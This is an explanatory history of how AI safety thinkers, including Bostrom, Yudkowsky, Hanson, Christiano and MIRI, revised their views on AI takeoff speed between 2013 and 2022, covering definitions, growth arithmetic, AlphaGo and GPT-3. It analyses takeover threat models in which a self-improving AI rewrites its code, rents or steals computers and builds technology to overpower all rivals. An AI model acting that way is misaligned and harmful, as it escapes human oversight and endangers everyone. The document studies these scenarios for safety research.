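# How AI safety thinkers, funders and laboratories revised their views on AI takeoff, 2013 to 2022

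## What takeoff means, and how the words changed between 2014 and 2018

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The term is used mainly in AI safety, the field that works on keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. People in the field care about how long takeoff lasts because that affects which precautions are possible. If it lasts days, governments cannot react, and the only precautions will be those that developers took beforehand. A takeoff that lasts years, with weaker systems coming before stronger ones, lets researchers try their methods on the weaker systems and repair what fails.

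In 2013 the best-known writers on AI risk expected takeoff to be abrupt. By 2022 many safety researchers, the largest funder of their work and the safety teams of several AI companies were planning for a more continuous takeoff, though often still a very quick one by ordinary standards. It is hard to tell how far people had changed their forecasts, because the vocabulary changed over the same years. Someone who expected a takeoff of about three years would have called it moderate in 2014 and could have called it slow in 2018.

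The history has five main groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose best-known member is Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the most influential case for fast takeoff. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (making AI do what people intend), and AI Impacts, a small group that looks for historical evidence bearing on the future of AI, made the opposing case in 2018. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, later built a quantitative framework for estimating takeoff speeds. The safety teams of the AI laboratories needed some view of takeoff to plan around. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to set out the case for the view its two writers associated with OpenAI, though neither was fully persuaded by it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full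 range of human mental abilities.) The fifth group is machine-learning researchers at large, most of whom never wrote about takeoff and whose opinions are recorded mainly in surveys.

### Four questions under one word

Arguments about takeoff often conflate four things that can vary separately: how fast it happens in calendar time, how continuous it is, how far one project leads the rest, and how much AI affects the economy beforehand.

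The simplest sense of takeoff is calendar speed, the time that passes between an AI of roughly human ability and one far beyond it. People in the field use "timelines" for the separate question of when the human-level system arrives. A takeoff of one week could begin in 2030 or in 2130.

A takeoff is continuous if each AI system is only somewhat better than its predecessors, so that weaker versions of a powerful system come first. A discontinuity is a jump in ability far larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such jumps by the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to reach the same improvement. In computer chess, for example, the group counts a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. It excludes cases in which a quantity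 goes from zero to something, because the measure would then count even trivial events, such as the first scooter of a new brand, as infinitely many years of progress.

In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett (2020) defined a continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI develops roughly as one would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. He noted that a curve can be mathematically continuous and still be nearly vertical, which is why some people preferred "gradual" or "incremental". He also noted that an extrapolation depends on the period of history it uses. Someone who projected eighteenth-century progress onto the nineteenth century would have missed the industrial revolution, which looks like a break when viewed over a few centuries but more like one step in a long acceleration when viewed over ten millennia.

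Continuous progress can still be fast in calendar time. An intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress speeds up sharply, could in principle happen in small steps throughout. AI Impacts acknowledges that there would strictly be no discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that people living through it might not notice the difference if growth sped up enough.

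An older dispute was mainly about whether one project would pull ahead of all the others. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account for general readers, begins with the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, which thousands of people followed on a blog. In Yudkowsky's scenario, called "foom" or "hard takeoff", a single system improves itself until the rest of the world can no longer control it. Hanson expected many projects to advance more or less together. People have since labeled his view "slow", which Barnett considers a mistake because Hanson thought machine intelligence could make the world economy double on a timescale of months. Hanson doubted that any project or system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

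The remaining question is whether the world will look much as it does today until shortly before vastly superhuman AI appears, or whether weaker systems will already have transformed the economy by then. Christiano thought this was his real disagreement with advocates of fast takeoff.

*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on a personal wiki, sorts several writers by similar questions, and they fall into more than two camps. Yudkowsky expects little change beforehand, a discontinuity, and one project far in front. Christiano takes the opposite view on all three, though both expect an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked with AI Impacts, is listed as expecting large changes beforehand and no discontinuity, but still one project gaining a decisive advantage. The page calls this last combination a little unstable, because a project with that much power could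 probably cause a discontinuity soon afterwards.

### Bostrom's clock and Christiano's doublings

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) mostly dropped the older terms and classified takeoffs by how long they last. He measured the time from a machine of roughly human intelligence to one far beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the book, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one.

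The categories differ in how much people could do during a takeoff. Governments could respond and developers could test gradually stronger systems if it took decades, but most of what matters would happen inside one project if it took days. A takeoff that was "slow" in this sense was therefore desirable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, thought it so much better that researchers should perhaps prefer AI modelled on the brain, because such an AI would be opaque and so might have more difficulty improving itself rapidly.

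Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, kept the word but changed the test. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and as fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling. The four years have to end before the one year begins. If the intervals could overlap, the test would be empty, because any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year period in which output at least doubles, provided the economy was not shrinking. Christiano expected a slow takeoff on the grounds that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually comes first.

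The two definitions look like this side by side.

| | Bostrom, 2014 | Christiano, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Time from human-level machine intelligence to far beyond all of humanity | How abruptly the growth of world output speeds up |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | A complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling |
| Moderate | Months or years | No such category |
| Fast | Minutes to days | The first one-year doubling comes without a complete four-year doubling before it |

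Barnett noticed that Christiano's two cases leave out a third, in which world output never doubles in a year. He called this "no takeoff".

Doubling times are easier to judge as growth rates. If output grows steadily and doubles in *T* years, annual growth is 2^(1/*T*) − 1. A doubling in 25 years means growth of about 2.8% a year, close to the world economy's rate in recent decades. A doubling in four years means about 19% a year, and a doubling in one year means 100%. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings of world output since the year 0, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. The first took a thousand years, the one that ended in 1860 took a century, and the quickest, which ended in 1975, took fifteen years. Since then, doubling has taken twenty years or more. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore requires a four-year doubling, nearly four times as quick as any on that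 list. In the fast takeoff he contrasted with it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

Kokotajlo applied the four-to-one ratio to past growth for AI Impacts, asking whether the economy had ever doubled in some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found a probable case around the beginning of agriculture, about 9000 BC, where an earlier doubling over 24,000 years seems unlikely, though the records are sparse. The 300 years after 1300 nearly qualify. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, before a decline. By this measure, a fast takeoff would be very rare, though perhaps not unprecedented.

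A takeoff that only just passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff would be moderate in Bostrom's terms, because it would take years. If world output doubles over four years and doubles again in the next year, it quadruples in five years. If the doubling time instead halves at each step, from four years to two and then to one, output grows eightfold in seven years. Christiano's own forecast was also moderate in Bostrom's terms. He thought the gap between AI that could lift growth to about 50% a year and AI that could lift it to 100% would likely be years, rather than months or decades.

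The two definitions match only roughly. Christiano's test has no upper limit, so a takeoff spread over a century would pass it too. A more serious mismatch is that Bostrom measures takeoff from the first human-level machine, and much of the growth that Christiano's test measures could happen before then. For example, weaker systems might double world output over four years, and the first human-level machine might then become vastly superhuman within a week. That takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test but fast by Bostrom's categories.

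A takeoff can also be continuous and still count as fast by Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but is such a small share of the economy that it barely affects total output until it is nearly transformative. As an invented example, suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and grows tenfold every year while everything else stands still. Total output goes from 100 to 109 after one year, 199 after two and 1,099 after three. AI output grows at a steady exponential rate throughout, but the first one-year doubling of total output begins when that total has risen by little more than a tenth.

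This makes opinions from the period hard to compare. A person who said "moderate" in 2014 and "slow" in 2018 may not have changed their mind. Even someone who moved from Bostrom's "fast" to Christiano's "slow" might have kept their old forecast of what happens after human-level AI and added a new belief about the years before it.

### The trouble with "slow"

Some readers disliked Christiano's use of the word from the start, because "slow takeoff" suggests decades in which society gets used to human-level robots, while he was describing a few years of upheaval. Almost seven years later, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the complaint most fully. Its author had long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time, and thought that the confusion had wasted a great deal of argument and that policy-makers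 would misread the term in the same way, with worse results.

The post's author weakly expects smooth takeoffs to come sooner on average, a stronger claim than that they need not be late. If useful AI arrives step by step, developers can speed up their work by using each system to help build the next, whereas they get little help from AI before the end if the capable system appears all at once. Christiano had made a related claim in 2018, when he wrote that slow takeoff seemed to mean a larger impact on the world, sooner.

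Yudkowsky rejected this in his exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that "sooner" only makes sense relative to the date at which superintelligence comes within reach, and the two sides do not agree on that date. He added that people who expect slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. He would have drawn the "slow" curve starting a little before the "fast" one peaks and reaching the top after it. He has a point about which forecasts people tend to hold together. The argument in the LessWrong post still holds, because it compares two ways of getting to powerful AI from the same starting point, whatever any particular person believes about dates, but it supports only "may arrive sooner".

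The post offers "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements, or the older "soft" and "hard". It also accepts "continuous" and "discontinuous", but says people probably won't put up with the extra syllables. Several commenters thought that no pair of words would do. One pointed out that a takeoff can be smooth, short and far in the future. For example, if the first transformative system needs 3 × 10^33 computing operations and superintelligence needs 10^34, both could be a long way off, but steady scaling might still take developers from the first to the second in a year. Another commenter observed that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and preferred to name a starting point and an end point and give the time between them.

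Usage has not settled. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates slow takeoff with economic growth of 10–30% a year before a further acceleration, and fast takeoff with large gains in ability over days or even hours. Its description of "slow" is close to Christiano's and its description of "fast" is close to Bostrom's, but an eight-month takeoff would not fit either description well.

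## The case for fast takeoff as it stood in 2013 and 2014

Most of the expectations that people later revised come from two texts. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He announced it as a more compact successor to his 2008 debate with Hanson. In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought a similar argument to a much larger audience.

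Both develop an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow once a machine surpassed people at all intellectual work, because it would also surpass them at designing machines. Yudkowsky thought it depended on how large the return was at each round of improvement, and he used the first nuclear reactor to explain why. In a pile of uranium, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons each one produces is called *k*, and the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942 had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same *k* on their own,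 the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky used *k* as a metaphor for the returns an AI gets from reinvesting its intelligence. If *k* is below 1, each improvement helps the AI find only a smaller one, and progress gradually stops. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. If it is far above 1 and the gains come back promptly, the first system to reach that point gets far ahead of all others, which is the outcome Yudkowsky expected. Prompt returns matter because gains compound. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if every gain is reinvested, far more than one that returns a hundredfold after a year. An AI would therefore rewrite its own code, or rent or steal existing computers, rather than wait years for new chip factories.

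In the scenario Yudkowsky considered typical, a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government builds an AI that starts a run of self-improvements that does not level off. Eventually the AI can predict protein structures well enough to design molecular machinery, which it uses to build technology that no human rival can match. Yudkowsky did not commit to a speed for the period before superintelligence, which he thought might last anywhere from seconds to years. Bostrom's forecast also allowed for a takeoff lasting years. People who later described the 2013–14 position as a firm forecast of hours or days made it narrower than it was.

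### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom organised the question around one relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom said the relation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure the quantities in it. But it separates the question of how hard people and machines will be working on the system during takeoff from the question of how much each unit of work will achieve.

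The work of improving the AI can come from the project, the rest of the world, or the AI itself. In an invented example, people supply nine units of optimization power and the AI supplies as many units as its level of intelligence, which starts at one. The AI then does a tenth of the work. When its intelligence reaches nine, it does half, and after that it does most. Bostrom called the halfway point the crossover. Beyond it, any gain in the AI's intelligence produces a nearly proportional gain in the work going into the next improvement.

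The AI's progress after the crossover depends on recalcitrance. To simplify the arithmetic, we can ignore the human contribution from then on, reset the AI's intelligence *I* to 1 at the crossover, and assume that its optimization power equals *I*. Recalcitrance also starts at 1, and time is in years.

| Recalcitrance as the AI improves | Equation | Growth | Time to 10× | Time to 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
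| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | d*I*/d*t* = *I*² | Faster than exponential | 0.9 years | just under 1 year |
| Stays constant | d*I*/d*t* = *I* | Exponential | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Rises with the square root of *I* | d*I*/d*t* = √*I* | Quadratic | 4.3 years | 61 years |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | d*I*/d*t* = 1 | Linear | 9 years | 999 years |

Growth is exponential when recalcitrance stays constant and faster than exponential when recalcitrance falls. In the top row, the equation gives infinite intelligence after exactly one year, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth before then. A fairly mild increase in recalcitrance lengthens the climb from seven years to six decades.

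Computing speed has at times doubled about every 18 months, with human researchers whose thinking did not get faster. In Bostrom's terms, steady effort that yields exponential progress means recalcitrance is falling. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the researchers ran on the computers they were improving. The first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and the infinite series would end after 36 months. He did not believe the 36-month figure, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. He used the example to show why a trend that depends on human researchers should steepen once the researchers speed up.

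Exponential growth can be slow, as in an economy that grows by 0.75% a year. To get a fast takeoff from constant recalcitrance, Bostrom also needed a short doubling time. He thought it might be as short as seconds if the gains came from algorithms or from resources already on hand, and longer if someone had to build factories. The equation does not determine which of these would happen, so the case for a fast takeoff depends on the particular reasons for expecting easy gains near the human level.

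### Cheap gains near the human level

One reason to expect a fast takeoff was that human-level AI might depend on a single missing insight. If everything else is in place when researchers find it, Bostrom wrote, the system could jump from below human level to far above it without passing through the stages between. He also described a case in which steady progress would be invisible until late. Suppose an AI has a set of specialised problem-solving tricks and a weaker faculty for general reasoning, and always uses whichever gives the better answer. Programmers could improve the general faculty for years without changing the system's performance. Once the general faculty overtook the specialised tricks, performance would start to climb as fast as general reasoning had been improving.

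Another reason was spare hardware, which Bostrom called a hardware overhang. If the right software takes long enough to find, computers will be cheap by then, and researchers can run many copies of it at high speed. A million dollars could buy thousands of times more computing power for a system that first runs on a personal computer, and custom chips might add another factor of ten to a hundred. Bostrom acknowledged that a program which already needs a supercomputer would cost far more to scale up. The argument therefore loses most of its force if developers reach human level by using nearly all the hardware they can afford. Yudkowsky could not rule out that possibility. He suspected, but was not sure, that such an AI would have more to gain from better algorithms, since it would have been using hardware to make up for bad ones.

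An AI might also improve quickly by reading text it had not yet read. Bostrom imagined an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer. It thinks faster than an adult but knows much less, so overall it is about as capable as a human. A few weeks later, it has read the whole Library of Congress. The argument works only if the AI reaches human level before it has absorbed what people have written.

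Bostrom presented these as ways in which recalcitrance *could* be low, and he conceded that no change of this size had ever happened at such a speed. He thought a fast takeoff was likely because he also expected optimization power, the other half of the ratio, to grow. He expected investors and researchers to work hard on a system that showed great promise, and then the system to take over the work. As the table shows, that is enough for a fast takeoff only if recalcitrance does not rise much at the same time.

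### The evolutionary argument and Christiano's answer

Yudkowsky's main evidence against rising recalcitrance was human evolution. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains and mostly the same gross anatomy, yet humans have been to the Moon. If intelligence got steeply harder to improve, he argued, each step should have taken natural selection much longer than the one before. But on the rough dates he used, *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years to evolve from *Australopithecus*, and modern humans took only 1.8 million to evolve from *Homo erectus*.

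He made a subtler argument from the size of the brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with less tissue, and extra thinking is of little use, the species should evolve a smaller brain and use the energy elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. By the same reasoning, better algorithms might make additional computers more valuable to an AI.

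Selection for intelligence probably intensified as hominids came to rely on it, which complicates the record because stronger selection may have been compensating for greater difficulty. Yudkowsky replied that this could not hide a steep decline in returns, because a mutation with too small an advantage hardly spreads at all. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has a 6% chance of spreading through a whole population, and in a population of 100,000 it needs about 768 generations to do so. As the advantage shrinks, the chance falls and the time rises proportionally.

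Yudkowsky took more seriously the objection that the great gain was language. Humans are numerous and pass on what they learn, so crossing that threshold may explain much of why they, and not chimpanzees, reached the Moon, and an AI could not cross it again. He answered that people cannot copy skills directly from one brain to another, duplicate their best scientists, or rewrite their own minds, so it would be odd if they had already crossed every large threshold. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how large the remaining gains are.

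Bostrom borrowed a related idea from Yudkowsky. On a scale of intelligence that begins with mice, the village idiot and Einstein are very close together, although people think of them as opposite extremes. An AI might therefore seem stupid for decades and then pass the whole human range in a month or so.

Christiano gave the best-known answer in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that natural selection favored chimpanzees that were good at being chimpanzees. Science, technology and the accumulation of culture, which later made humans so powerful, contributed little to that, so evolution hardly selected for them. Easy improvements in those abilities therefore remained, and a small change could produce an enormous gain. AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements early and in small steps.

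The answer weakens the inference from a short evolutionary step to a sudden jump in AI. It is less effective against Yudkowsky's claim that returns had not diminished, but Christiano did not need to deny that claim, since he also expected an intelligence explosion eventually. The answer also assumes that developers know what to aim for. If a whole field spends years improving the wrong thing, it will be in much the same position as natural selection was with chimpanzees, and someone could still find, by chance, an easy change with very large effects.

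### One project against the rest of the world

A fast takeoff matters politically because it can make a short lead decisive. Bostrom observed that in past races for technologies such as nuclear weapons and rockets, the runner-up was usually months or years behind. A project with a six-month lead would complete a week-long takeoff before any rival began, but would have rivals for nearly all of a ten-year takeoff. Bostrom therefore thought a fast takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage, and that a moderate one could go either way.

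Hanson read the book in 2014 and still could not accept, as in 2008, that one project would get so far ahead. In such a "local" explosion, a project with a tiny share of the world's resources would go within weeks from being weaker than a single person to overpowering everyone. To do that, it would have to become better at innovating than everyone else combined, and he could not see what would give it that advantage.

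Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which both brains and software do by combining many specialised modules. A broadly capable system probably needs thousands of good modules, and no single change would improve them all. In nine years of working in AI, he had never seen one reasonable choice of overall architecture do hugely better than another. Most of the value lay in getting many details right, and teams that found an improvement usually sold it. If better software makes it easier to write better software, that helps outsiders nearly as much as the project that wrote it. A project that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up the revenue it needs to grow. He compared the idea of one project pulling far ahead to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and picturing a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop.

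In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson supported this with research finding that most innovation consists of many small things with an occasional larger one, and with citation counts, in which no academic field looks "lumpy". These averages over ordinary research make a single decisive insight unlikely but do not rule it out. Whether any technology has ever advanced in a sudden jump is a separate empirical question. Hanson allowed an exception for software copies of scanned human brains, because a copy that almost works is of little use.

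Yudkowsky had already written a reply of sorts in 2013. He agreed that countries rarely pull far ahead of one another, because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could import what others had already discovered. But hominids did pull far ahead of chimpanzees, because chimpanzees could not import hominid genes. Yudkowsky asked whether AI projects would be more like countries or more like these species. One project could pull ahead if designs differed so much that one system's improvements were useless to another, or if the leaders kept their methods secret. Projects would advance together if their systems were similar and they traded improvements freely. He leaned towards expecting one project to pull ahead, mainly because he expected returns so large that a lead of seven days could become unbridgeable. He also acknowledged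 that open-source chess programs had improved faster through sharing, and that this had moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

Bostrom's framework suggests a further reply. The rest of the world may have more talent than any single project, but that talent is not working on the project's system. After the crossover, the system supplies its own labour and can copy itself, so thousands of modules no longer require thousands of people. This answers the blacksmith comparison only if the project reaches the crossover well before its rivals. If several firms have systems of similar ability, each can copy its own, and Hanson's objection stands. After reading Yudkowsky's passage on the subject, Hanson concluded that they differed mostly over how much architecture matters. Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, as support for his view on that question.

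Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from measured trends, such as past accelerations of economic growth, and distrusted new abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that those trends all came from a world in which human brains stayed the same, and that there was no reason to expect them to continue once that changed. Neither method could settle the question in 2014, when no AI was doing a noticeable share of AI research.

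### What the position implied

Taken together, the two texts suggested the following about the road to powerful AI. Neither author held every point with certainty.

- A project of modest size could get there first. Bostrom mentioned small academic teams and "nine hackers in a basement" alongside secret state programs, and Yudkowsky thought a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy enough computing power to match the useful research effort of the whole human race.
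- There might be little or no warning. Progress could look hopeless until a breakthrough showed that the end was close, and even a moderate takeoff could stay secret while it happened.
- Earlier systems would give limited help. They need not transform the economy first, and experience with them might not carry over, so researchers would have to solve the main safety problems in advance and probably get them right at the first attempt.
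- Self-improvement, especially an AI rewriting its own code, would drive the takeoff. Better algorithms would count for more than additional hardware, and the AI could begin improving itself before it surpassed people at everything.

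## How advocates of fast takeoff took in deep learning and scale

When Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote these texts, nobody knew what kind of program would first come close to general intelligence. Over the next few years deep learning became the leading candidate. In deep learning, developers train a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers, instead of writing out the program's skills themselves. They usually train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each number in the direction that reduces the network's errors. The result looks little like the AI Yudkowsky had described in 2013, which would pull ahead by rewriting its own code. Even so, he came to think that deep learning was stronger evidence against Hanson's views than against his own. It is less clear whether deep learning also favored his views over Christiano's.

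### AlphaGo and the first round with Hanson

In October 2015 AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, became the first program to beat a professional at the board game Go without a handicap. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, posted during the third game, Yudkowsky (2016) thought the match fitted the "local" takeoff he expected better than it fitted Hanson's view.

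DeepMind had a big insight and jumped far ahead, although it had published its recipe for the October version. As far as Yudkowsky knew, it had not worked with the companies that sold Go programs, and it had used very few of the small refinements in the best open-source ones. It did reuse Monte Carlo tree search, a well-known way of judging a move by sampling many possible continuations. When Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that AI companies were not trading components with one another, Hanson answered that AI was still terrible and that trading would increase as it improved. AI had improved by 2016, but Yudkowsky saw no more trading than before.

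He also thought the speed was a warning. By his reckoning, machines and the best human players had been evenly matched for a week in late January. He expected more powerful AI to advance in jumps as researchers applied big insights to more and more hardware, and this seemed to be starting before AI had begun to improve itself.

After AlphaGo lost the fourth game with some strange moves, Yudkowsky added notes saying that the loss partly invalidated what he had written, and that the range in which a machine is stronger than people but still has flaws they can exploit might be wider than he had thought. He also wrote that MIRI had not thought much about AI that is "superhuman with bugs", partly because such systems appear only in cases where AI does little or no self-improvement, which MIRI was just starting to consider. So in early 2016 MIRI still assumed, in most of its thinking about advanced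 AI, that the AI would improve itself.

Hanson replied in *How different AGI software* that a Go program was too narrow to test the question. A small, secretive team at a single firm can often improve one product, and occasionally one innovation makes a large difference to it. Nations grow more steadily because their growth combines the work of many teams. He argued that an AI with nearly human ability at almost every mental task in the economy would be as broad as a nation, while a Go program is only as broad as a product. On this view, lumpy progress in Go was roughly what one would expect of ordinary software.

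Hanson asked believers in a local takeoff to assemble a dataset of software projects and show him a class of AI programs that combined unusual breadth with unusually large jumps. A commenter offered a small example from another board game, Arimaa, where a program had also recently beaten the human champion. Of the roughly 400 rating points at issue, a couple of changes had added about 80 each, a few had added between 25 and 35, and many had added less. This is the pattern Hanson expected, though it comes from a single program.

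### AlphaGo Zero

The first AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from the rules alone and used one neural network instead of two. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses both to look several moves ahead, and it chooses better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to better match the search's choices and the results of the games, which improves the next round of searching. After three days of playing itself, the program was better than any human, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo. It needed only four of Google's custom chips to play, although training it took far more hardware.

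Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He understood Hanson to argue that rapid gains would be prevented by the need for accumulated knowledge of each subject and for many specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better for it, and it was much simpler than Hanson's argument implied. If nobody else could build it, Yudkowsky wrote, the reason was either that Google had chips others could not get or that DeepMind had expertise others lacked. Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human in about two years, with people doing all the redesigning. That suggested to him that something like foom was possible without self-improvement.

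He admitted that he had not foreseen any of this and had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. He thought he had lost because reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own was. He may have been right about the direction of his error, but the error also means that his theory had not predicted the one case he was now using to support it.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn everything by playing itself. He replied that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. Someone could still argue that the real world contains facts that are very hard to learn however fast one thinks. He proposed writing that assumption down and watching for evidence against it, because so much would depend on it.

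Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had changed the question. Hanson had never denied that AI could make quick progress at one task, but he still doubted that one system could outgrow everyone else across the whole economy. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and none has come close to human-level AI on its own. He still expected broad ability to need many such tools in complicated combinations, and AlphaGo Zero added only one more. To learn how complex a broadly capable system has to be, he would look at the human brain, the best example so far.

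Hanson was right about breadth. AlphaGo Zero had mastered one game, and its quick learning depended on a perfect simulator that always identified the winner. But it was more significant than just another tool. A commenter on Hanson's reply objected that earlier programs for games like chess and Go had captured the structure of the game in complicated combinations of features, and that AlphaGo Zero improved on them by removing the complications. Another commenter, who leaned towards Hanson, said two things would push him towards Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems growing more capable without growing more complex. The language models of the next few years came closer to providing that record than any game-playing system had.

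### Sooner, but not necessarily faster

MIRI's plans also changed in these years, mostly because its staff had revised their timelines. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), research staff had on average become moderately more confident that someone would build AGI before 2035, though there was no consensus and they still saw a medium-to-high probability that it would take longer. They mentioned the growing money and talent in the field, the number of leading groups now openly pursuing AGI, and AlphaGo. MIRI also put more weight on the possibility that AGI would share features with current machine learning. None of these views was a forecast of how fast takeoff would be. MIRI planned to work more closely with existing laboratories, because a shorter wait for AGI leaves less time for important new ones to appear.

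MIRI's interpretation of AlphaGo in this update is hard to reconcile with the one Yudkowsky had given a year earlier. He had credited DeepMind's lead to a big architectural insight. MIRI instead stressed that existing techniques had met surprisingly few obstacles when researchers applied them at scale, and concluded that fewer breakthroughs might remain between current AI and human ability. Both interpretations can be partly true, but they favor different expectations. One group can jump ahead unexpectedly if the gains come from insight, but if known methods keep improving with more computation, other groups can see what is working, and the leader is more likely to be whoever can pay for the computation.

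In December, MIRI (2017) described how it thought the transition could go well. A project that takes security and safety seriously gets far enough ahead to spend substantial time on precautions. It then builds an AGI with only the abilities needed for a few scientific and engineering tasks, and uses the results to end the period in which somebody else's AGI could cause a catastrophe. MIRI thought most kinds of AGI could not be made safe afterwards without a delay of several years. As in 2013–14, it assumed that one project would need a substantial lead and that a project without one could not delay that long.

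A year later, Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 update our new research directions* that MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimization as an alternative to gradient descent. The text suggests that MIRI nonetheless believed deep learning could lead to AGI. MIRI was not trying to match machine learning on efficiency or ease of use, and Soares said its algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon. It wanted methods that people could understand well enough to aim at a chosen goal, because it feared that ordinary methods would succeed first.

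Soares compared the danger to human evolution. Natural selection, a process with no understanding behind it, produced people whose goals only loosely match the spread of their genes, as birth control shows. Developers might likewise reach AGI through "huge amounts of gradient descent" and find that it pursued goals they had not intended. So by 2018 MIRI took seriously the possibility that AGI would come from large-scale training of systems nobody understood. The update gives no takeoff speed for that case.

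### How Yudkowsky read GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, published measurements of how language models improve with size. These are networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. As developers used more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the models' prediction error fell along a smooth curve. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. For computation, the law has roughly the form

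error ∝ *C*^(−*a*)

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training and *a* is a small constant. If *a* is 0.05, which is close to OpenAI's figure, ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 11%, and a thousand times as much reduces it by about 29%. Later that year OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. It could translate, answer questions and attempt many other tasks after seeing a few examples, although nobody had trained it for each one.

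These results supported Yudkowsky against Hanson, because one fairly simple design, trained on a great deal of text, had learned a wide range of skills without a separate part for each. But the improvement came in measurable steps as models grew larger, which supported Christiano against Yudkowsky. The scaling laws do not settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, since they describe prediction error, and a smooth fall in error could still produce a sudden gain in an important ability.

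In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky took part in a series of written conversations with Christiano, the researcher Richard Ngo and others. Ngo asked how far GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky made a limited concession to the gradualist side, calling GPT-3 some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and saying that this view seemed close to Christiano's.

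It was limited because he thought GPT-3 had the wrong kind of generality. He argued that gradient descent can memorise shallow patterns much faster than evolution can lay down genes, so a network can cover a wide range of tasks while still being less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He granted that very large networks of this type might develop somewhat more gradually than humans had evolved. But he still took the short evolutionary step from apes to humans as proof that a deeper kind of generality is possible, and he thought developers might find it before the shallow kind had spread through the economy.

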